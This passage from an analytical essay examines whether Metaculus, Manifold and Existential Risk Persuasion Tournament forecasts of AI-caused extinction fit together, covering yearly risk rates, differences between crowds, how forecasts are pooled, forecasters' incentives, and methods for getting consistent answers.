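| The same, if the risk is even until 2100 | 50% | 70 years | 1.0% |
| Extinction within five years of AGI, early 2025 | 7% | 5 years | 1.5% |
| The same question, October 2025 | 2% | 5 years | 0.4% |

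The list of questions beside Anthony's shows that by some point after mid-May 2026, the forecast on the five-year question had dropped to 1%, with 168 forecasters. That is 0.2% a year. Using the mean instead of the median makes an even bigger difference. In October 2024, the median on will_aldred's question was 1.0%, which implies 0.2% a year, while the mean was 13.2%, which implies 2.8% a year.

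One way to reconcile the 50% with the much lower five-year forecasts is that much of the risk comes more than five years after AGI. If the 50% accumulates at a steady 1% a year until 2100, the risk of existential catastrophe in the first five years after AGI is 4.8%. The 7% forecast from early 2025 is higher than that, so this much delay could not explain it even if every existential catastrophe killed everyone. The 2% forecast from October 2025 fits if about 41% of existential catastrophes are extinctions.

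But this solution conflicts with the extinction forecast, which stood at 1%. If 41% of the catastrophes are extinctions, AGI in the late 2020s implies a 21% chance of extinction by 2100. The October 2025 curve put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 32%, so these early arrivals alone would contribute more than six percentage points to the chance of extinction.

One mix that fits the forecasts, given AGI before 2030, is a 2% chance of extinction in the first five years, a 1% chance of extinction later in the century, and a 47% chance, at any time, of an existential catastrophe that leaves people alive. Multiplying the total 3% chance of extinction by the 32% chance of AGI before 2030 gives just under 1%. That accounts for the whole extinction forecast, leaving nothing for AGI after 2030 or for causes other than AI, though rounding would give some room. The extinction risk in this mix is 0.4%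 a year for five years and then about 0.016% a year, so two thirds of it falls in the first five years.

That is a strange belief for anyone who expects extinction to be slow. In a 2026 Manifold market by Kendiukhov on how AI would kill everyone, if it did, the leading answer was a gradual monopolisation of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. The market mostly records opinion, but such a gradual process would put most of the extinctions after the fifth year. The forecast of the wait for superintelligence also suggests later risk. On Anthony's list, the median wait after weakly general AI was 28.1 months, but a quarter of the probability was beyond 117 months, so the chance of a wait longer than five years is between a quarter and a half. The five-year count on will_aldred's question starts later, with the first general AI system, which lowers that chance, but the most dangerous systems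 might well appear after the five years end.

### Risk per calendar year on Metaculus

The forecast on lbiii's question was 2% in October 2025. Spread over the 74 years left until 2100, that averages 0.027% a year. To see how the risk changes over time, we also need a forecast of when the catastrophe would happen.

Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) collects forecasts of when the last human would die in that case. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that this would happen before May 2033, 50% before February 2046 and 75% before 2086.

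These shares need rescaling before multiplying by 2%, because the date question runs to 2300 and lbiii's stops at 2100. The last quarter of the probability covers 2086 to 2300. If it is spread evenly over those 214 years, only 1.6 percentage points of it fall before 2100, so about 77% of the extinctions in the date question happen by then. The 2% covers only that 77%, so each of the first three quarters accounts for 25/77 of the 2%, or about 0.65 percentage points instead of 0.5.

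| Period | Share of AI extinctions before 2300 | Rate per year, ignoring the 2300 horizon | Rate per year, with the 2% fitted to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to May 2033 | 25% | 0.066% | 0.086% |
| May 2033 to February 2046 | 25% | 0.039% | 0.051% |
| February 2046 to mid-2086 | 25% | 0.012% | 0.016% |
| Mid-2086 to 2100 | 1.6% | 0.002% | 0.003% |

Both calculations give a yearly risk before 2033 that is more than five times the yearly risk after February 2046. The first row also averages over a period that includes a rise in risk, since the date curve from early 2025 peaked in mid-2031.

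The date question is a fairly unreliable input because it has few forecasters and the newest ten or so carry half of the weight. In January 2025, when Metaculus had 61 forecasts, the median was November 2050 and a quarter of the probability was after July 2111. A month later, with five more forecasters, the median was March 2046 and a quarter of the probability was after January 2101. The early quartile was much steadier, staying between November 2032 and July 2033 in every copy from January to November 2025, so the estimate of the rate before 2033 hardly changes. The later dates moved a lot, but even January's curve gives a rate of only about 0.012% a year after 2050. The two questions also don't describe quite the same event. A population would fall below 5,000 some time before its last member died, so the true rates for lbiii's event should be slightly more concentrated in the early years.

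Another question avoids the problem of the horizon by asking when an AI catastrophe will happen if there is one this century. It uses the Ragnarök series' definition of a catastrophe, a 10% fall in population. In October 2025 the median of its 164 forecasters was April 2036, with a quarter of the probability before September 2029 and a quarter after December 2051. The Ragnarök forecasts put the total chance of such a catastrophe at about 9.5%. Combining the two gives a rate of 0.6% a year until September 2029, 0.4% from then until April 2036, 0.16% until the end of 2051 and 0.05% for the rest of the century. The initial rate is about ten times the one from lbiii's question, but the rates change over time in much the same way.

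A change in the Ragnarök series also supports the 2%. By October 2025, the forecast that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people had fallen to 26%, from 50% early in the year. Multiplying 26% by 9.5% gives a 2.5% chance of AI killing that many, which is just above lbiii's 2%, as it should be. The same change lowers the series' implied chance of extinction from AI from 1.0% to about 0.5%, which leaves more room for other causes within the 1% on jzima's question.

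### Why the calendar rate falls

A falling calendar rate doesn't have to mean that forecasters expect AI to become safer. To get the risk in a given calendar year, take each possible arrival date, multiply the chance that AGI arrived then by the risk per year at that distance from arrival, and add up the products. As long as the total is small,

risk in year t ≈ P(AGI arrived in year t) × h₀ + P(AGI arrived in year t − 1) × h₁ + …

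where h₀ is the hazard rate in the year AGI arrives, h₁ the rate a year later, and so on.

This estimate spreads the 2% from will_aldred's question evenly over the five years after AGI arrives, or 0.4% a year, and assumes no risk after that. It also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. On the October 2025 timeline, the chance in June 2033 that AGI has arrived within the previous five years is about 28%, so the risk per calendar year is 28% × 0.4%, or 0.11%. By the middle of 2045 that chance is about 10% and the risk 0.04%. By 2060 they are about 4.5% and 0.02%. The risk falls by more than four fifths in 27 years because AGI is less and less likely to have arrived recently.

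These figures are close to the ones in the table, although they come from different questions. If AGI is what Bostrom calls a step risk, the timeline forecasts alone would therefore produce roughly the early peak on Metaculus.

### Manifold's ladder of deadlines

Manifold's extinction markets form a ladder of deadlines. In early 2025 the two for 2030 stood at 13% (Yudkowsky's) and 5% (Martin Randall's), and those for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 between 12% and 13%. If we take the middle of that range for 2060, the implied rates are:

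| Period | Starting from Randall's 5% | Starting from Yudkowsky's 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 to 2030 | 1.1% a year | 2.9% a year |
| 2030 to 2060 | 0.27% a year | Below zero |
| 2060 to 2150 | At most 0.013% a year | At most 0.013% a year |

Yudkowsky's market breaks the rule about deadlines. If the price for 2060 was below 13%, traders thought extinction before 2030 was more likely than extinction before 2060. If it was exactly 13%, they assigned no risk to the thirty years in between. The discrepancy is at most one percentage point, and the early cancellation of Yudkowsky's market may explain it. The eight-point gap between the two markets for 2030 is the more serious inconsistency, because both describe the same event.

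The near-zero rate after 2060 is easier to defend. A trader might think that AGI will almost certainly have arrived by then and have either killed everyone or become safe. On the Metaculus curve of October 2025, AGI has an 8% chance of arriving between 2060 and 2099. If that AGI had a 13% chance of causing extinction, it would add only one percentage point to the total, which is about the gap between the lowest and highest prices in these markets. Traders who agreed with the Metaculus date question would need a larger gap. On that question's forecast, if AI causes extinction before 2100, there is about a 23% chance that it happens after 2060. With a total of 12.5%, the 2060 market would then be priced about three points below the 2100 one.

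Dillard's 2100 market is not thinly traded, with 814 traders and about 4.2 million mana traded by June 2026. Its price of 14% implies an average risk of 0.2% a year until 2100, more than seven times the average on lbiii's question. The platforms' forecasts therefore differ far more in the level of the risk than in when it is highest.

### A yield curve for AI deaths

In *The curve of AI death*, a LessWrong post, the Manifold user Scrooge McDuck suggested that ideal markets on AI risk would have something like the bond market's yield curve, which plots interest rates against the time until the borrower repays. An investor can use the rates on a five-year and a ten-year bond to work out the rate for the second five years. The same calculation gives the risk between two deadlines, with the chance of survival in place of the present value of a future dollar.

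McDuck wanted markets on AI deaths because other prices are a poor guide to the risk. People sometimes take calm bond markets as evidence that no AI disaster is near. Some, including the economist Tyler Cowen by McDuck's account, doubt that people who fear a disaster are sincere, because those people don't go into debt. McDuck thought heavy borrowing would usually be a bad bet even for someone who expected AGI soon.

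McDuck's markets all have the same deadline, before 2029, but vary the number of deaths, so comparing them shows how the probability changes with severity, not with time. McDuck started from the idea that plagues, wars and financial disasters tend to follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size cuts the probability by the same factor. If that factor were two, a 55% chance of an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people would imply about 28% for 10,000 deaths and 14% for 100,000. McDuck accepted that the curve for AI might be "spikier", but doubted the arguments for an almost binary one, in which AI kills a few people and then everybody.

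Early 2025 prices did not show such a slope. The price for 10,000 deaths was mistakenly one point above the price for 1,000. Even equal prices would have implied that every AI disaster that killed a thousand people went on to kill ten thousand. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, except the one for 100,000 deaths, which had 28. McDuck had also left open whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, and had called synthetic plagues a massive risk, so traders could disagree about the rules as well as the danger.

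A larger inconsistency appears at a higher death toll. In March 2025 Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which had seven traders and requires the deaths to occur within three months, stood at 5%. Humanity can't die out in under five years without losing more than 5% of its population in some three-month period, so this price should have been at least as high as the 13% on Yudkowsky's market. Yudkowsky commented on the lower-priced market that AI kills everyone in most cases that would qualify, and described that market as being about the narrower case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still pays out.

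### Is the early peak a belief?

Thin trading can explain a price that is off by a point, and it probably explains part of the flat stretch from 2060 to 2150, since few people will tie up mana for decades to correct it. But it can't explain the early peak on Metaculus, where members don't trade, and a thin market doesn't always produce an early peak. In February 2026 another Manifold market, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, had eight traders and divided the possible dates into non-overlapping periods. The traders gave 3% to dates before 2030, 14% to 2045–2050, 31% to 2075–2100 and 22% to never. The implied risk per year, given that no such disaster has happened yet, is 0.8% until 2030, 4% in the late 2040s and 3.5% in the last quarter of the century.

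Markets on disasters short of extinction give better evidence, because winning traders could still collect. In early 2025 traders gave a 32% chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, which is about 8% a year. A market on a million deaths or $1 trillion of damage before 2070 stood at 44%. Taken at face value, the two prices imply a risk of only 0.5% a year from 2030 to 2070. This exaggerates the fall, because some disasters would cause enough damage to count in the first market but not the second. Even so, the prices imply a higher annual risk before 2030 than after.

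The skilled general forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 expected nearly the opposite. They put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. That is about 0.001% a year up to 2030, 0.036% a year over the next two decades and 0.028% a year after that. The AI experts gave rates several times higher, but they too put the lowest yearly risk before 2030 and the highest between 2030 and 2050. The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, when many people expected AGI much later than they do now. Because the risk per year depends heavily on when AGI is expected to arrive, the change in timelines could explain most of the difference.

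A declining rate can also come from uncertainty alone. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to two theories, one in which AGI brings a 10% risk every year and one in which it brings none. Right after AGI arrives, her rate is 5% a year. If nothing has gone wrong after ten years, it is 2.7%, and after thirty it is 0.5%. The risk is constant under both theories, but her rate falls because each safe year makes the dangerous theory less likely. Averaging the forecasts of a crowd that includes both optimists and pessimists would produce a similar curve.

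If the risk is concentrated before 2030, Manifold's price for extinction by 2100 should drop as those years pass. Starting from 12.5% in early 2025, and with no other news, it should have fallen by June 2026 to about 11% if Randall's market was right about the risk before 2030, and to about 9% if Yudkowsky's was. Instead it rose to 14%. There was a lot of other news in that time, so the rise doesn't prove that the early prices were wrong. But traders who believed in a 2.9% yearly risk would have needed enough bad news to add almost five points.

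## Why the forecasts fail to fit

In the autumn of 2025, forecasts on Metaculus implied about a 30% chance of existential catastrophe from AGI, while the direct forecast for extinction was 1%. Catastrophes that leave people alive could explain the gap, but hardly anyone argues that they would make up 29 of every 30 existential catastrophes. The gap probably also comes from the tests that define AGI, differences in who answers each question, the use of medians, and the lack of any reward for being right. These causes vary considerably in size, and some offset others.

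### Harmless systems that pass the tests

A forecast of AGI on Metaculus is a forecast that some system will pass a list of tests. In January 2026, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether such a system would be dangerous. In *AI Risk timelines*, Greg_Colbourn (2026) inferred a 10% chance of AGI that year from published forecasts, including Metaculus' question on weakly general AI, and wanted the world to treat the 10% date, instead of the median, as its deadline for banning superintelligence. The commenter fergusq replied that nothing in those forecasts implies danger. Apart from the Turing test, the items on Metaculus' lists are narrow tasks, and a company could train a system on exactly those tasks to win headlines. The result of a Turing test depends heavily on who the judges are and what they know about the system.

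Colbourn accepted that his post had skipped a step. He added that AGI would automate AI research and quickly improve itself into a superintelligence, which would be the lethal system. He also pointed out that Metaculus requires one "unified" system to pass all four tests, and thought that any such system would be general enough to do much else. But fergusq argued that a single neural network trained on four tasks is unified in Metaculus' sense, so someone could tune an existing language model for the tests without making it better at anything else. Colbourn accepted this but said that nobody seemed to be doing it.

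He suggested a better trigger, the ability to do AI research as well as the best staff at AI companies, but noted that humanity might have passed the point of no return by the time anyone could resolve such a question. fergusq agreed that people who worry about automated research should forecast it directly, but gave an example of how hard such a question is to write. One Metaculus question asks when an AI system could, on request, build a programming system able to write speech-transcription software "from scratch". According to fergusq, any modern coding model can already do this with public data and a standard design. Others seem to read "from scratch" as requiring a new design, so the combined forecast does not describe a single event. According to Metaculus' guidance, administrators settle a question only by its resolution criteria, whatever its background text implies, and forecasts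 provide poor information when careful readers interpret those criteria differently.

The weights and the risks in the implied total may describe different systems. The timeline crowd forecasts when a system will pass the tests, but someone who enters a risk of existential catastrophe probably has a more powerful system in mind. Multiplying the probabilities of early dates for the weaker system by the risks from the more powerful one would make the total too high.

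The size of the error depends on how long after AGI the dangerous system arrives. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked Metaculus members for the wait between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and in mid-November 2025 the median was 28.7 months. If this whole wait came after the stronger system that the arrival periods refer to, shifting the October 2025 timeline 28.7 months later would lower the chance of arrival before 2030 from 32% to about 15%, and the implied total from 30% to about 26%. Many forecasters expect a much longer wait, and allowing for them lowers the total to roughly 22%. The delay therefore explains between four and eight percentage points.

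A stronger assumption is that most systems that pass the tests would never lead to anything dangerous. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question will not be a real AGI. If only the other 24% of cases carried any risk, the total would fall to about 7%, which is still seven times the extinction forecast. The assumption also removes too much risk, since a real AGI could well follow a system that only passes the tests.

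The tests may also be too strict. In late October 2025 Metaculus members expected a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions, 22.4 months after weakly general AI, whereas the median on casens' question was 32.6 months. An oracle doesn't have to assemble a model car, as the robotics test requires. If a dangerous system can exist before any machine passes that test, a catastrophe could happen before "AGI" arrives, and the sum over arrival periods leaves out that possibility. Including it would raise the implied total and widen the gap.

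### Different crowds

The questions that feed the arithmetic have very different numbers of forecasters. These are the figures from the autumn of 2025:

| Metaculus question | Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first general AI system | about 1,800 | June 2033 |
| Extinction before 2100, any cause | about 1,700 | 1% |
| AI as the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | 433 | 27% |
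| Wait from weakly general AI to superintelligent AI | 332 | 32.8 months |
| Extinction within five years of AGI | 142 | 2% |
| Existential risk by date of AGI | 104 | 40% for 2025–2029, 29% for the 2030s |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 76 | 2% |

The crowd that forecast the conditional risks is about 6% as large as the timeline crowd and is probably not a random sample of it. Someone who sees no existential risk in AGI has little reason to open a question about how that risk varies with the date. The question was also publicized early on in a thread for people who already worried about AI.

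Selection of this kind could in principle explain the entire gap. In January 2025, the more worried half of the forecasts on lbiii's question averaged about 37%. A hundred forecasters drawn mainly from that half could produce an implied total of 30% or more, even if each of them gave a consistent answer to the extinction question. Their answers would make up only about 6% of the forecasts on that question, too few to move its median of 1%.

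One result suggests that the selection is not that strong. The question about extinction within five years of AGI also supposes AGI and has a small crowd, yet its median was only 2%. If conditional questions attracted only alarmed people, the median should have been high too. The mean was much higher, so some alarmed people did answer, but they were a minority. The same sort of crowd therefore gives low figures for fast extinction and high figures for existential catastrophe, which suggests that the wording explains much of the difference and selection only some of it.

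Crowds can still differ widely on almost the same question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended on 31 October 2022, included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Between 32 and 34 of them gave a median date of 2060 for an advanced AI system, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Forecasting Research Institute. On the same day, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was 2040. Both definitions include a two-hour Turing test, a broad question-answering test and the APPS programming problems. The tournament's definition adds playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the Metaculus definition adds assembling a model car. The tournament's list is, if anything, easier, so the twenty-year difference came mostly from who was answering.

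The same issue arose in the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post that collected forecasts from Metaculus' Ragnarök series. A reader noticed that the risks from named causes added up to about 14%, the same as the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause, and asked whether Metaculus members saw no danger from unknown sources. Other commenters cautioned against that conclusion because different people forecast on each question. Another pointed out that the century could contain several catastrophes, so the separate risks may correctly add up to more than the risk of a catastrophe from any cause.

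A small crowd's forecast is also unstable. On a question with 104 forecasters, the dozen most recent forecasts carry half of the weight. On 28 October 2025, the list beside casens' question showed a 40% risk if AGI arrives in 2025–2029. On 14 November, the question's own page showed 50%, which may have been one member's entry. If 40% was the community's figure, the implied total of 30% was about three points too high.

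### What pooling does to probabilities

The imaginary forecasters Ann, Ben and Carl were each coherent, but their medians broke the rules of probability. A less extreme example, with Dana, Emil and Fay, shows how the result depends on the method of combining forecasts. All three think that catastrophe can come only through AGI.

| | Chance of AGI | Risk given AGI | Overall risk | First two columns multiplied |
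|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Emil | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Fay | 60% | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| Median | 60% | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| Average | 56.7% | 28.3% | 10.8% | 16.1% |
| Geometric pool | 60% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 13.2% |

The geometric pool takes the cube root of the product of the three probabilities that an event happens, does the same for the probabilities that it doesn't, and scales the two results to add up to 100%. Each method gives a higher risk when it combines the first two answers separately than when it combines the overall risks. As with Carl, Dana's high conditional risk gets full weight in the pool even though she thinks AGI is unlikely. If the forecasters instead ranked in the same order on how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, the product of the two medians would exactly equal the median overall risk.

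Averaging has an important property called marginalisation. If the three forecasters split "catastrophe" into cases, such as catastrophe after an early AGI and catastrophe after a late one, averaging each case and adding the averages gives the same total as averaging their totals. The geometric pool lacks this property. If they forecast three outcomes (AGI with catastrophe, AGI without it, and no AGI), the pooled risk of catastrophe is 12.6%. If they forecast only catastrophe or no catastrophe, it is 9.5%, even though their beliefs are the same.

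The geometric pool has a different advantage, external Bayesianity, which means that people get the same result whether they pool before or after learning something. If AGI arrives, the geometric rule gives Dana, Emil and Fay a 22.0% risk whether they update first and then pool, or pool their forecasts of the three outcomes first and then update. Averaging gives 28.3% if they update first and 19.1% (10.8 / 56.7) if they pool first.

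*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) cites two 1984 proofs by Christian Genest about rules for combining forecasts. Among rules that return the agreed figure when everyone agrees, only weighted averages preserve marginalisation, and only weighted geometric pools preserve external Bayesianity. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that, as a result, no formula has both properties except the trivial rule of copying a single forecaster. The median has neither property.

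Statisticians disagree about which property matters. In 1981 Kevin McConway treated marginalisation as a point in favour of averaging. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) objects with the case of a Mr X, who asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, Mr X should stop trusting that person's answer about where Nixon lives, but fixed weights don't let him. Similarly, a forecaster's timeline may be a reason to trust her less on risk. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that external Bayesianity is not an appealing requirement when people start from different beliefs, and the example of the three forecasters shows why someone might agree. Once AGI has arrived, Emil, who gave it 90%, has done better than Dana, who gave it 20%. Averaging before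 updating gives his view of the risk more weight, which is why the pooled figure drops from 28.3% to 19.1%.

Individual forecasters may also be incoherent, for instance because they answer two questions months apart. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines an epidemiologist, Amira, who gives a flu pandemic in a particular year a 50% chance and its absence a 10% chance. Another expert, Benito, gives 20% and 60%. A weighted average with 40% of the weight on Amira gives 32% and 40%, which still don't add up to 100%. A geometric pool, scaled to add up to 100%, gives about 50% for each, but the scaling hides the experts' incoherence and doesn't establish what either of them believes.

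On Metaculus, pooling can explain little of the gap between 30% and 1%. The effect in the table depends on people who rate AGI as very dangerous but doubt that it will arrive. In October 2025 the community's curve put only about 4% on AGI arriving after 2100 or never, so few members can have much doubt. To be consistent, someone who is nearly certain of AGI must give almost the same risk with and without the condition.

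Using medians matters more when forecasters split into two camps. If 52% of them say 1% and 48% say 40%, the median is 1%, but if three in a hundred switch to the higher forecast, the median becomes 40%, while the mean rises by little more than one point. This probably explains the worst contradiction on Metaculus, in early 2025, when the forecast for extinction within five years of AGI was 7% and the forecast for an AI-caused collapse to 5,000 people was 2%. The means Metaculus displayed for the same two questions were 13.2% (October 2024) and 19.1% (January 2025). With a 90% chance of AGI in time, the first mean implies a collapse risk of at least about 12%, which is consistent with the second. A few people who enter 99% can raise a mean a lot, but means keep the two forecasts consistent as long as the same people answer both questions with similar weights and have little doubt that AGI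 will arrive in time.

When a quantity has a long upper tail, the median forecast is lower than the expected value. *Metaculus and medians* argued that a median forecast of deaths was four to seven times too low for its purposes, because forecasters' distributions gave a large probability to much higher numbers.

Long tails also explain a mismatch described in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post by Chris Leong. At the end of October 2025, the medians for the two AGI questions were September 2027 and June 2033, about 68 months apart, but when asked directly about the wait, members forecast 33 months. The title of the wait question mentions superintelligence, but Leong found that it used the same definition of strong AI as the question on the general system. One commenter suspected that too few motivated people were around to correct the numbers.

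They may need no correction. Counted from the end of October 2025, the quartiles and median for weakly general AI were about 5, 23 and 66 months, and those for the wait, on the list beside Anthony's question, were 9, 33 and 135. Treat each set as three equally likely values. Adding every date to every wait gives nine sums:

14, 32, 38, 56, **75**, 99, 140, 158, 201

The middle total is 75 months, although the two medians add up to 56. Either a late start or a long wait is enough to make the general system late, but it arrives early only if the start is early and the wait is short. Using three values is crude. Smooth curves fitted to the same quartiles put the median for the general system between the middle and the end of 2033, and the community's own median was June 2033. If the length of the wait does not depend on when it starts, as this calculation assumes, the two Metaculus medians and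 the forecast of the wait fit together almost exactly, and the gap can be explained without stale forecasts or different crowds.

### Forecasts nobody will collect on

Linch, one of the most active forecasters on Metaculus in 2020, distrusted its forecasts of existential risk because members had no incentive to do well on these questions and got no useful feedback. Most members also had too little practice with low probabilities to know whether their 1% should have been 0.1%, and at the time the site accepted nothing below 1%. Linch had also seen a single comment of their own, which they did not think especially insightful, move the community's estimate by about 10%. In a comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Linch added that such biases may be worse on long-term questions than on short-term ones. Linch thought the best counterargument was that Metaculus publishes its numbers,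 so its errors are visible, while other sources may have larger errors that are hidden.

Some Metaculus members joke that the best strategy on the extinction question is to enter the lowest possible number, since nobody will be there to take away their points if they are wrong. Linch thought some of them might be serious. Someone replied with estimates of about a 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the member is alive, and a 15% chance that she still cares about her points. Together these give roughly a one in 10,000 chance that the points will matter to her, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the expected gain.

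The incentive to understate the risk of extinction is stronger on questions that resolve sooner. If humanity survives the five years after AGI, members could receive their scores for will_aldred's question in the 2030s. On the site's Baseline scale, someone who honestly forecast a 50% chance of extinction would then score 0, while someone who entered the minimum of 0.1% would score 99.9. If extinction happens, no one receives a score. This pushes the five-year forecast down but hardly affects the question about existential risk by arrival date, which stays open until 2125. Incentives may therefore have widened the gap between the 2% on the five-year question and the 40% or 50% on the other.

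On Manifold, the lack of a payout after extinction affects direct and conditional prices differently. Someone who buys YES on extinction to express a view loses the whole stake in a direct market. In a market conditional on superintelligence by 2030, they get it back if the condition fails, which traders in April 2025 thought 76% likely. Expressing alarm therefore risks the least mana where the condition is least likely, which raises conditional prices relative to direct ones. Traders who want to make mana have the opposite effect. Buying NO in a direct market priced at 14% costs 86 mana and returns 100 in 2100, a gain of about 0.2% a year. If "Doom if AGI by 2040?" means extinction and settles in 2040, buying NO at a YES price of 45% would cost 55 mana and bring an expected gain of 34 for someone sure of being alive to collect, or about 3.5% a year. These traders should therefore have pushed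 the conditional price down much more than the direct one, but it stayed at 45%, probably because hardly anyone trades there. Expressive buying in a market this thin could account for the entire twenty-point gap between the chance of extinction implied by Manifold's AGI and doom prices and its direct price for extinction by 2100.

Forecasts also go out of date. Metaculus acknowledged that some forecasts "grow stale" in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, which announced a button for renewing an old forecast. Under the site's automatic withdrawal rule, a forecast made in October 2022 on the question about existential risk by arrival date could stand until the end of 2032.

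Old conditional forecasts push the implied total up. In October 2022 the Metaculus median for a general AI system was 2040, so AGI before 2030 would have been a surprise, and a member might reasonably have taken it as a sign of sudden, uncontrolled progress. By October 2025 the same timeline question gave AGI before 2030 a 32% chance, and the implied total now weights risks entered in 2022 by that higher probability. If the 2022 curve gave AGI a 15% chance before 2030, 35% in the 2030s, 30% from 2040 to 2059 and 15% in the rest of the century, the implied total with the November 2025 risks would be about 24% instead of 30%. Old forecasts therefore explain perhaps six points at most, because newer forecasts get most of the weight and some members will have updated both answers.

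The answer format can also introduce error. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a finding that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. The commenter took this as strong evidence of anchoring, the pull of numbers suggested by a form, and wondered whether experts and superforecasters would show it too. Metaculus members answer in percentages on a slider that starts at 50%. If they are anchored, both their direct and conditional forecasts are too high, but the conditional ones could be further off, because a member who is unsure what AGI would do has less reason to move far from 50%.

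### The same people on both sides

Asking one group for the date, the conditional risk and the direct risk removes the difference between crowds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this, although only in a survey after the event. The usual summary is that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 when they supposed that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar's figures show what was compared:

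| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, everyone in the tournament | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI extinction by 2100, survey respondents only | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |

The quadrupling is from 0.225% to 1%, among the 78 superforecasters who answered the survey. The 1% is only about 2.6 times the better-known figure of 0.38%, which came from 88 people.

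The superforecasters' numbers pass the test. A 13% chance of AGI by 2070 times a 1% extinction risk in that case contributes 0.13 percentage points to their total of 0.225%. The other 0.095 points must come from the remaining 87% of cases, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those cases. Extinction would then be about nine times as likely if AGI arrives by 2070 as if it arrives later or never, which is a strong but coherent opinion. The experts' numbers also pass. Their 20% chance of AGI times a 6% risk contributes 1.2 of their 2 points, which leaves a 1% risk in the remaining cases.

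The survey also asked about "transformative AI", meaning AI in a world where the economy grows by more than 15% in a year. Superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070 and again put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if transformative AI happened. Together, these forecasts contribute 0.04 percentage points of extinction risk, which fits even more easily.

The match depends on reading the conditional question as a question about AI. The tournament had asked whether AI would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000, while the survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from any cause was also 1%, so on a literal reading the arrival of AGI did not change their median forecast. Timing may also have mattered, because the survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, after the tournament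 forecasts had closed. ChatGPT came out during that time, and forecasters who became more worried would have raised their conditional figure but could no longer change their direct one. Unlike the tournament, the survey did not reward accuracy or let forecasters discuss their answers with each other.

The definition of AGI matters more than any of this. The survey defined it as AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour in full, or that transforms the world as deeply, and superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. The much smaller group who answered in the tournament gave a median date of 2060 for a system that passes four tests, which implies more than a 50% chance by 2070. Another tournament question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, or roughly 42% by 2070. Either timeline contradicts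 the survey when combined with the 1% risk, read as a risk from AI. Fifty per cent of 1% is 0.5%, more than twice the 0.225% that survey respondents gave, and 42% of 1% is 0.42%, also above it. Whether superforecasters look coherent therefore depends on which of their AGI forecasts one uses, and it is an error to multiply a test-based timeline by the risk from a more powerful system.

The low probability of AGI also allowed the superforecasters' conditional forecast to be much higher than their direct one. With a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, the conditional risk can be at most 7.7 times the direct risk, and theirs was 4.4 times. On Metaculus in October 2025, AGI had a 96% chance of arriving before 2100, so for the same kind of catastrophe and the same deadline, the conditional forecast could be at most 4% higher than the direct one. If the direct forecast were 1%, the conditional forecast could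 be no more than 1.04%.

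## Ways of asking that make the answers fit

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters its conditional question only after the direct forecasts had closed, so anyone who noticed that their answers conflicted could no longer fix them. A better survey would collect all the forecasts at the same time and show each person where theirs conflict. Researchers have also tried adjusting forecasts afterwards to make them consistent, choosing better questions, and designing a market whose prices are always consistent with each other.

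### Showing people their own clashes

Suppose Gita enters a 75% chance of AGI by 2041, a 10% risk of extinction by 2100 if that happens, and a 2% overall risk of extinction by 2100. The form shows her that the first two numbers imply an overall risk of at least 7.5%. Since only she can tell which number she chose carelessly, she decides whether to raise the overall risk to at least 7.5%, lower the conditional risk to 2.7% or less, or lower the chance of AGI to 20% or less.

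The Forecasting Research Institute used a check like this in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the four conditional pairs on Metaculus. The researchers asked eight superforecasters and eleven AI experts for the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, the chance of some nearer event, and the risk if that event happened. When the chance of the event multiplied by the risk given the event exceeded the total risk, participants were asked to revise, and the researchers followed up with anyone whose answers still clashed. Participants often gave inconsistent answers at first, although most of the superforecasters had long records of accurate prediction.

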